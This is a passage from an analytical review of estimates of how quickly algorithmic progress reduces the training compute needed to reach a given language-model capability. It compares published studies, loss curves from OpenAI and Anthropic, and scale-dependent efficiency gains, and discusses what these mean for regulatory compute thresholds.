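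A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at about 1.19 a year on a natural-log scale. Dividing by 0.45 gives a growth rate of about 2.6 a year for effective compute. Subtracting growth in actual training compute, which accounts for roughly half of that, leaves the part due to better methods. The paper's own estimate of that part is 1.265, or 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×.

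This is close to the 2.7× from Ho and colleagues, even though Whitfill and colleagues include the benefit of post-training and use a more practical measure of capability. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the upper end of the interval is 37× and e comes from only two families of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how much can depend on which families are chosen.

### Ho's overall guess and later estimates

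After reviewing these studies, Ho guessed a rate of 10× per year. The figure is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, which Ho thinks no published estimate fully captures. Ho did not use a formula to derive it and jokes that it could easily change.

Ho gives two main reasons to believe that r is at least several times a year. Methods with different weaknesses all point to rapid progress, and individual cases are consistent with it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models to estimate from this difference that r is 2× to 5× a year.

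People inside AI companies have better data but publish less of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they found that better algorithms cut the price by a factor of 3.22 a year for models with published parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, treats this estimate as agreeing with the pretraining rate of Ho and colleagues and pools the two. The estimate is only indirect evidence for a threshold on training compute, because a model can become cheaper to run without needing less compute to train.

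Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained the models themselves, so they did not have to guess how much compute was used. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained different combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At that budget, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and improvements in recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year. This is the lowest of the recent estimates, but it comes from runs a million times smaller than the EU's threshold, using only public methods and no post-training.

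### The estimates side by side

The figures below all show how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The ranges are of different kinds, so a wider range does not always mean a less certain estimate.

| Estimate | Models and measure | Yearly fall | Range | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given | Whole training run, no post-training |
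| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) | Whole training run, no post-training |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× | Pretraining only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama generations) | Pretraining and some post-training gains |
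| Same, most efficient models | Same | 9× | 3–40× (across Llama generations) | Same |
| Same, single regression | Same | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | Same |
| Same, direct observation | Same | 10× (median) | 2–400× (across capability bands) | Same |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) | Pretraining and some post-training gains |
| Scher, median of levels | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× (across levels) | Pretraining compute, but post-training gains included |
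| Scher, weighted mean | Same | 57× | Same | Same |
| Scher, overall guess | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | Same |
| Ho's 2026 review | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | All training compute, including post-training |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | None given | Pretraining only |

The estimates that leave out post-training range from 1.7× to 2.7× a year, and every estimate that includes some of its benefit is higher. Post-training must account for part of the difference, but the studies also differ in period, method and choice of models. The estimates that include post-training are more relevant to a threshold, because a developer that stays below it will still fine-tune its model and train it to reason. Their central figures range from 3.5× to 57× a year. If a capability initially needs ten times as much compute as the threshold, the threshold would cover it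 for 22 months at the lowest of these rates and 7 months at the highest.

None of the rows uses models from 2026. The only evidence for these so far is indirect, and comes from the pretraining losses that OpenAI published for 13 models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The logarithm of perplexity, OpenAI's measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. These rates are not estimates of r, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. To estimate r from them, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model.

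## Why do the estimates differ so much, and is the decline speeding up?

For language models, central estimates of r, the yearly fall in compute needed, range from 1.9× to 57×. Some of that spread is error, which better data would reduce. The rest exists because researchers measure different things. Anson Ho, who reviewed the pretraining estimates for Epoch AI, found that they range from about 1.1× to 300× a year when their error bars are included. Ho attributes this wide range mainly to a shortage of good data.

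### Guessed compute and short intervals

Most figures for training compute are outsiders' estimates, and how much a wrong one distorts r depends on the time between the models. If two models came out T years apart, and the compute estimate for one of them is off by a factor of w, the yearly rate is off by a factor of

w^(1 ÷ T)

A threefold error distorts the annual rate by a factor of 1.7 if the models are two years apart, 3 if they are one year apart and 9 if they are six months apart.

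Many of Scher's trend lines cover less than a year. At the 45-point level of the Intelligence Index, all six record-holding models date from February to September 2025. Compute falls about 300-fold along that line in less than seven months, which extrapolates to 30,000× a year. The 50-point level has only two models, released five weeks apart, and their compute differs by about 8%, which extrapolates to 2× a year. Neither rate is much use for predicting a whole year. Ho mentions a line elsewhere with a slope of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year, and treats it as an obvious outlier.

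Missing models can also distort the estimates. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which was left out for lack of a good compute estimate. It would have been the first model at the level of xAI's Grok 3 and may have used less compute. Had it been included, Grok 3 might not have counted as a record-holder, and the decline from that level would look slower. Leaving out an efficient model at the end of a trend line makes the decline look too slow instead.

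### How much is extra compute worth?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a rate of about 4× to 20× a year, depending on which generation of Llama models is used to measure how much capability extra compute adds.

The answer moves so much because k enters the calculation twice. A smaller k leaves more of the rise in capability for better methods to explain, and it also makes each unit of that rise equivalent to more compute. Rearranging the equation C = k · log F + b shows both effects at once:

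r = e^(yearly rise in C ÷ k) ÷ yearly growth factor of compute

The published rates are consistent with a capability score that rises by about 0.52 a year while compute grows about 3.7× a year. With those values, a slope (k) of 0.22 gives a rate of 2.9×, the average Llama slope of 0.168 gives 6×, and a slope of 0.12 gives about 20×. Roughly halving the slope therefore raises the rate about sevenfold.

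The lowest slope, 0.12, may be too low. Whitfill and colleagues noted that the largest Llama 3.1 model had too little data for its size. This wastes compute at the top of the range, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and so raises r. If this explains the low slope, the Llama evidence suggests a rate nearer 4× or 5×, though that would still mean applying evidence from one company to all developers.

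### Some developers are better than others

Ho and colleagues, who found the standard rate of 2.7× a year for pretraining, assumed that the quality of methods depends only on the date. This implies that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data on any given day, which is untrue.

Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If that means nine times slower on a logarithmic scale, r would be about 1.1, and the half-life would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

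Suppose some developers have always been five times more efficient than the rest, and nobody's methods ever improve. If the early models in a dataset come mostly from the less efficient group and the later ones mostly from the more efficient group, the compute needed will seem to fall by up to a factor of five, and an analyst who looked only at dates would mistake that for progress. The bias reverses if the more efficient developers also have the largest budgets. The fit then attributes some of the effect of their skill to extra compute, so k comes out too high and r too low.

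The extreme version of Whitfill's argument is hard to reconcile with other evidence. At 1.1× a year, a tenfold fall would take about two decades, yet Alibaba achieved roughly that between two of its Qwen models in seven and a half months. Patel and Han avoided differences in skill by having the same two people train all the models, and they still found 1.9× a year at small scale. Differences in skill could well make the 2.7× estimate too high, but probably not by enough to make the decline negligible.

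### Inflated benchmark scores

Studies that use benchmarks have a different weakness. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it much better at anything else, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both inflate the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, which distorts r. Constant inflation would cancel out, because r depends only on how scores change.

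The equation above gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose a year of test-specific training raises a new model's score by a tenth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale without making the model more capable. With k at 0.168, the higher score would look like a 1.9-fold saving in compute. A true efficiency gain of 5× a year would then be measured as more than 9×.

Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models do generalise to some extent beyond the tests. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to correct for it. Scher also had to use index scores for some older models that were only estimates by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which the company had tested directly, the median rate was 17× a year and the weighted mean 71×, compared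 with 16× and 57× in the full data.

### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

The comments under Scher's post contain the most detailed challenge to the fast estimates. One commenter argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for most of the result. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later developers could match them with much less compute without any great advance. The commenter would have preferred separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The commenter also objected that a reliable method would not produce rates ranging from about 1× to 19,000× a year, or to above 10^16× with Grok 4 included.

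Scher replied by removing models one at a time. Llama 3.1 405B lay close to the trend at its level and was not the most influential model there. Grok 3 had more influence, but without it the rate at the 45-point level was still about 3,000× a year. When Scher left out both models and recalculated everything, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought a drop from 57× to 44× was a lot for what was probably a single data point. One data point can account for the drop. The 45-point level carries 8 of the 68 units of weight in Scher's average, so lowering its rate from 30,000× to 3,000× is enough by itself to bring the mean down to 44×. Both then preferred a range to a single number. The commenter agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress, and found 16× to 26× reasonable, if perhaps slightly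 high, for the falling cost of a benchmark score. Scher agreed that test-specific training and leaked questions were important limitations. Their forecasts of what it would cost developers to match one particular model a year later were close.

They still disagreed about reasoning models. Scher counts reasoning training as a better method like any other, as an earlier analyst would have counted the transformer. The commenter answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a capability, and that reasoning models weaken the connection because they use much more compute on each answer. The commenter has a point if the aim is to measure total cost. But a threshold on training compute doesn't count compute used after training, so it does lose coverage when a model below the threshold reaches a higher score by reasoning.

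### The case for slow decay and the case for fast decay

Studies that measure pretraining alone give some reason to expect thresholds to last. They estimate gains of 1.9× and 2.7× a year, and unequal skill among developers may have inflated the second figure. A rate of 10× a year would also imply that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times more efficient than those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. At 2.7× a year, the factor would be about 350. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data, along with a few methods that help more in larger runs.

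Rumours from inside the companies may also exaggerate the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that talk of "10x/year" gains comes from comparing the compute used for a company's new, larger model with the compute the old methods would have needed to match it. In Davidson's invented example, this method gives a gain of about 3×, while comparing the old and new methods at the old scale gives 2.5×. The 2.5× figure is more relevant to a developer that stays below a fixed threshold.

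If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 2 to 3 each year, a threshold set at a tenth of the original requirement would cover that capability for two to three years.

The argument for fast decay is that pretraining studies leave out the gains from post-training and from copying stronger models (distillation). Ho cites DistilBERT, a small copy of the early language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train.

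The fast estimates also don't depend only on extreme outliers. In Scher's data, nine of the twelve capability levels have rates above 10× a year, and the median stays between 13× and 17× whether Scher excludes the doubtful compute estimates, the older models or the inefficient ones. At 16× a year, the same tenfold margin lasts ten months.

Much of the distance between the two cases disappears if the estimates are put in order and compared one step at a time.

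| Step | Ratio | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scher's weighted mean (57×) to Scher's median (16×) | 3.6 | How to average the levels, with one extreme level |
| Scher's median to *Rosetta Stone*, most efficient models (9×) | 1.8 | Benchmarks, models and statistical method |
| Most efficient to most capable models (6×) | 1.5 | Whose progress counts |
| Most capable models to Ho and colleagues (2.7×) | 2.2 | Finished models on benchmarks, or pretrained models on text |
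| Ho and colleagues to Patel and Han (1.9×) | 1.4 | Many developers' models, or small runs by one team |

The studies also differ in period and data, so these are not controlled comparisons. But the first step, which covers more than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale, comes only from choosing a different average for the same data. The third and fourth steps cover about another third. They reflect different questions, so the estimates on either side of each step can both be right.

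Thresholds usually depend on catch-up progress by finished models, so the faster estimates deserve more weight. A working range of 10× to 20× a year seems better than 2× to 3×. The slower rates fit a developer that has to reach a capability without a stronger model to learn from, which could happen if the companies that have the capability keep it and their models' outputs to themselves.

### A sharp bend in OpenAI's loss curve

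In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. The curve bends sharply in early 2026.

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a test text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that the models did not train on.

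Cotra and colleagues at METR fitted a slope of 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year since. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and has since risen by about 17% a year. METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

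Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicts text little better than GPT-4 did almost three years before, and that the improvement starts with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a visibly lower loss. OpenAI's models still became far more useful over that period, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning.

Some of the bend could come from how loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new one makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change in 2024 would make the early years look flatter than they were, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later. OpenAI also admits its test sample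 is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

### A weaker bend at Anthropic, and none in capability scores

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it beside OpenAI's. The two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

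Two broader capability scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index, the MCI, show no break in trend in early 2026. The MCI appears in the November capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If loss tracks intelligence, a sevenfold acceleration should be at least partly visible in these indices.

On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a tentative explanation. As Techkoll describes it, a model's score depends on how well it predicts text and how well it uses additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Both ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need. At OpenAI, the balance between these two factors has shifted over time. Better use of output could have raised scores in the years when loss barely moved, and better pretraining could have accounted for more of the gains in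 2026, so total scores would have kept rising at a fairly steady pace. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

OpenAI's earlier models show how large the second factor can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that 22-point gap is about 19 months of progress, none of which would show in the loss curve.

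Capability scores did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four capability measures. On three, progress was roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. The exception was WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no external tools. Companies have not aimed much of their reinforcement learning at such tasks, which may explain the difference. But the data from before reasoning models covers only about a year, so a change of pace could also have gone unnoticed.

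nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with posts up to late 2026, adds that the speed-up did not reach all companies together. OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company had one jump in pace, which suggests that both adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. A regulator who saw the second jump in the industry-wide trend could easily mistake it for a second acceleration.

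### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

One explanation is that methods are improving faster, perhaps because AI systems now do much of the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes METR's November assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI already speeds up AI research much more than Davidson had expected. That would matter a great deal for thresholds, because r would rise and stay high. But Anthropic, the company METR assessed, has the weaker bend of the two. If AI assistance were the main cause, we would expect Anthropic's bend to be stronger than the other company's, or at least similar.

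In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic account. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and could apply the accumulated research and use a backlog of unused computing power in several larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for one of the largest runs, since outsiders think these take three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing.

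A little mathematics favours gw. In the usual scaling law, loss falls towards a floor E as effective compute F grows:

L = E + B ÷ F^γ

where B and γ are constants. If F grows by a constant factor each year, loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches the floor. For loss to fall 7.1 times faster than before, the yearly growth factor of effective compute has to rise to at least its old value to the power of 7.1.

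| Yearly growth in effective compute before 2026 | Growth needed to make loss fall 7.1 times faster |
|---|---|
| 1.2× | 3.6× |
| 1.5× | 18× |
| 3× | 2,400× |

Nobody believes the last row. If the formula holds, OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining can hardly have grown before 2026, which is what gw describes. The 18× increase in the middle row is also plausible, since it could combine runs with 5× more compute, about the normal yearly growth for the largest runs, with methods that are 3.6× more efficient, also close to normal.

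If that is right, much of the steepness is temporary. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, twice the early pace and a third of the recent one. More than half of the total fall came in the last nine months.

The three explanations would affect a threshold differently. Extra compute puts a new model further above the threshold, so coverage doesn't suffer. A permanent increase in the pace of research makes every threshold lose coverage sooner. If r rose from 10 to 100, a tenfold margin would last 6 months instead of 12. Two years of research arriving together would have a sudden effect that then fades. At 3× a year, two years of better methods amount to a factor of 9, so a tenfold margin would be almost gone once other developers learned those methods, which might take a while because OpenAI keeps them private.

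The evidence so far fits a delayed increase in compute plus a backlog of research better than a lasting change of pace. Some real acceleration is still possible, especially since Anthropic's curve also seems to be getting steeper.

### What loss data can show about compute efficiency

A loss curve plotted against time doesn't show how much compute the models needed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is what a regulator would need.

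Mowshowitz notes that the published losses of GPT-4.5, the unusually large model, and the later GPT-5.5 are similar. If OpenAI published the pretraining compute of both, dividing GPT-4.5's by GPT-5.5's would give the total saving, and the time between the models would turn this into a yearly rate. This would be among the cleanest estimates available, because both models come from the same company and were tested on the same text.

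Even then, the conclusion would be limited because the test text is all code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one thing that companies are still adjusting, and a model that has read more code should predict code better, whether or not it has become more efficient at anything else. Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

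This matters for a proposal Pachocki made with the data. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. More efficient pretraining would not weaken such a limit as it does a FLOP threshold, because a better method lowers the loss and brings the model closer to the limit, however little compute the training used. But a company could stop at the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees this as a danger and also expects companies to use the wait to find better ways to train.

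Companies could settle much of the disagreement about r with a calculation that Davidson describes. They would train a small model with this year's methods and last year's amount of compute, then estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. Dividing that estimate by the compute actually used gives the yearly gain from better methods at a fixed amount of compute. The companies probably already have most of the numbers, because they train many smaller models to plan a large run.

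## Do small training budgets gain as much as large ones?

The calculation Davidson describes gives the yearly gain at one amount of compute. The lifetime formula uses a single r for every budget, but the biggest improvements in pretraining appear to help large training runs more than small ones.

### How one invention can have many sizes of gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a function of compute instead of a single number. (This work is separate from Gundlach's study of GPQA prices.)

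An example with invented numbers shows how the gain can vary. In the usual scaling law, the part of the loss above its floor E falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

L − E = A ÷ F^α

A and α depend on the method, and a larger α means a steeper line. Suppose α is 0.08 for an old method and 0.10 for a new one, and both reach the same loss at 10^17 FLOP. Beyond that point, each time the new method's compute grows tenfold, the old method's compute must grow by a factor of 10^(0.10 ÷ 0.08), or about 18, to reach the same loss.

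| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 10^17 | 1× |
| 10^21 | 10^22 | 10× |
| 10^25 | 10^27 | 100× |

If the two lines were parallel, the gain would be the same in every row.

A single invention can therefore look like years of progress. If a developer adopts the new method at 10^21 FLOP and then scales up to 10^25 without changing anything else, the gain over the old method rises from 10× to 100×. Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with steadily growing budgets. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token after another. They are always about 2× more efficient than ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement over those is zero.

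### Experiments with very small models

To find out which inventions behave like this, Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network earlier in each layer. Replacing a simpler rule for updating the parameters with AdamW, now a standard one, gave 1.67×, and a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44×.

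The combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. When the team put back four older components at once, efficiency was expected to fall by 3.55× based on the individual results, but it fell by 1.33×. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The team suspects that the parts of a modern model depend on each other, so removing one does more damage than its absence did in an older model.

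Patel and Han saw a similar shortfall. Their separate gains from data and recipes multiply to 1.9× a year, but when they trained the 2025 recipe on the 2025 data, the combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. The lower rate summarizes their study better because it comes from using both improvements together.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for improvements they could not test well: 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers. That brought the total to about 76×. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000× for the same period, 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as much.

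To explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, 2.5 above the floor. The fitted values of α were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. An early-style transformer had an α of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the many small improvements since 2017 seem to help about equally at every size the team tried.

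### How to divide compute between model and data

Another improvement, a better split of compute between model size and training text, depended on scale for a different reason. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, a study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow roughly threefold. Later research traced the mistake partly to the small size of the 2020 experiments.

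Gundlach and colleagues calculated the loss that a developer following the 2020 rule would reach, and how much less compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1× at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22, about 7× at 10^23, and 46× at 10^25, the EU's threshold. Developers with the smallest budgets wasted almost no compute by following the 2020 rule, which may be why nobody noticed the mistake sooner.

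The team calculated the combined efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of a typical notable model's budget in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers gives 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and the team suggests that better data, tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

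| Training compute (FLOP) | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | About 20× | 1.3× |
| 10^18 | About 155× | 1.6× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | About 3,360× | 2.1× |

The middle row comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up post from the same group. The post attributes the standard estimate of roughly 3× a year partly to better methods and partly to larger budgets. The budgets of notable models grew about 4× a year, and the larger budgets gained more from inventions that already existed.

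### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. That takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, using the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and the EU's threshold is 50 million times larger.

Small errors in slope can greatly change a gain extrapolated this far. The team made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's α a quarter larger or smaller. With the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total gain at the 2023 budget ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. When they changed the slope without holding that loss fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so their 88% share is less sensitive to slope errors than the 3,360×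 total.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper line. The Chinchilla calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated the gain from mixtures of experts, which they treat as a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. If either is right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the total.

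In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed dividing improvements into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones. They based this division on a review of published results, and estimated that the transformer gave a 20× to 50× efficiency gain in its first translation experiments. They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with and without various improvements. Two methods of reducing the computation needed for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, made the smaller model less efficient (0.67× and 0.52×) but were nearly neutral in the larger one (0.93× and 0.96×).

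Three of the improvements classed as compute-independent together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one. With just two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, this difference could be noise, but it suggests that some methods help small models more than large ones.

None of this work covers post-training, and neither team tested different training data. Those omissions matter for thresholds because better data can reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, even if architectures don't change.

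### Small budgets have gained too

The best-documented example of small-scale training is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The original run took less than 10^19 FLOP. METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP.

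At that pace, r would be about 6.5, but much of the progress came from catching up with existing techniques. By METR's classification, contestants got 6.7× from applying existing techniques directly, 3.0× from adapting them, and only 1.6× from ideas that originated in the contest. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore starts from the original GPT-2 of 2019 and finds about 1.6× a year with model size and data fixed, matching the rate in its own experiments at 10^18 FLOP. Gains were only slightly smaller in a contest for a model almost three times larger, but the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks will probably not scale.

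Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project gives a similar answer by another route. In Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the cost of matching GPT-2 at about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. That is 600× in seven years, or 2.5× a year, but it includes cheaper chips. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough breakdown:

| Source of saving | Factor | Reduces FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
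| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Yes |
| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5× | Mostly not |
| Better data | 8× | Yes |

The two sources that reduce FLOP together give 40×, or 1.7× a year. Byrnes wrote the post quickly, as a non-expert, and fitted the factors to a known total, so they are more a plausible story than a measurement. Byrnes estimates more broadly that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have brought less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Gains from tuning code to the hardware must run out, because no chip can be more than 100% busy.

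Small runs have steadily become more efficient, by 1.6× or 1.7× a year. That rate gives a half-life of 16 to 18 months, about twice the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues found.

The main evidence against slow gains at larger budgets is a forum estimate for GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives a central estimate of 170× fewer FLOP for a model of comparable ability. Even spread over all the time since 2020, that would be a gain of more than 2× a year. The post's author calls the estimates very uncertain.

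### Better data may help small models most

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters put too much weight on algorithms. Millidge's example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions chosen to suit the tasks people test. Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements.

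Patel and Han later ran almost exactly the test that Millidge proposed, and Millidge's bet on the data was right at their scale. They doubt that the result carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training data carefully. A large model has capacity to spare, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it many times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality. Forethought cites research in which filtering helps at small budgets but not at large ones.

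Unlike the transformer, better data could therefore bring its largest gains at small scales. The size of these gains depends on what counts as better data. The GPT-2 replications used 3 to 10 times fewer tokens than the original, but OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by repeating a small dataset many times. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain from quality alone at 2× to 4×, and attributes the rest to using data more sensibly. It considers Millidge's view more plausible for specialised tests, where the right examples matter most.

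Data also spreads easily, since anyone, including a developer far below every threshold, can download a carefully filtered public dataset. The expert-written material that the leading companies buy is harder to get, but a smaller developer can instead train its model on the outputs of those companies' models (distillation).

### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

A method that helps only at large scale can still be discovered with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for each original paper. About half would have been possible under a cap of either the FLOP used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

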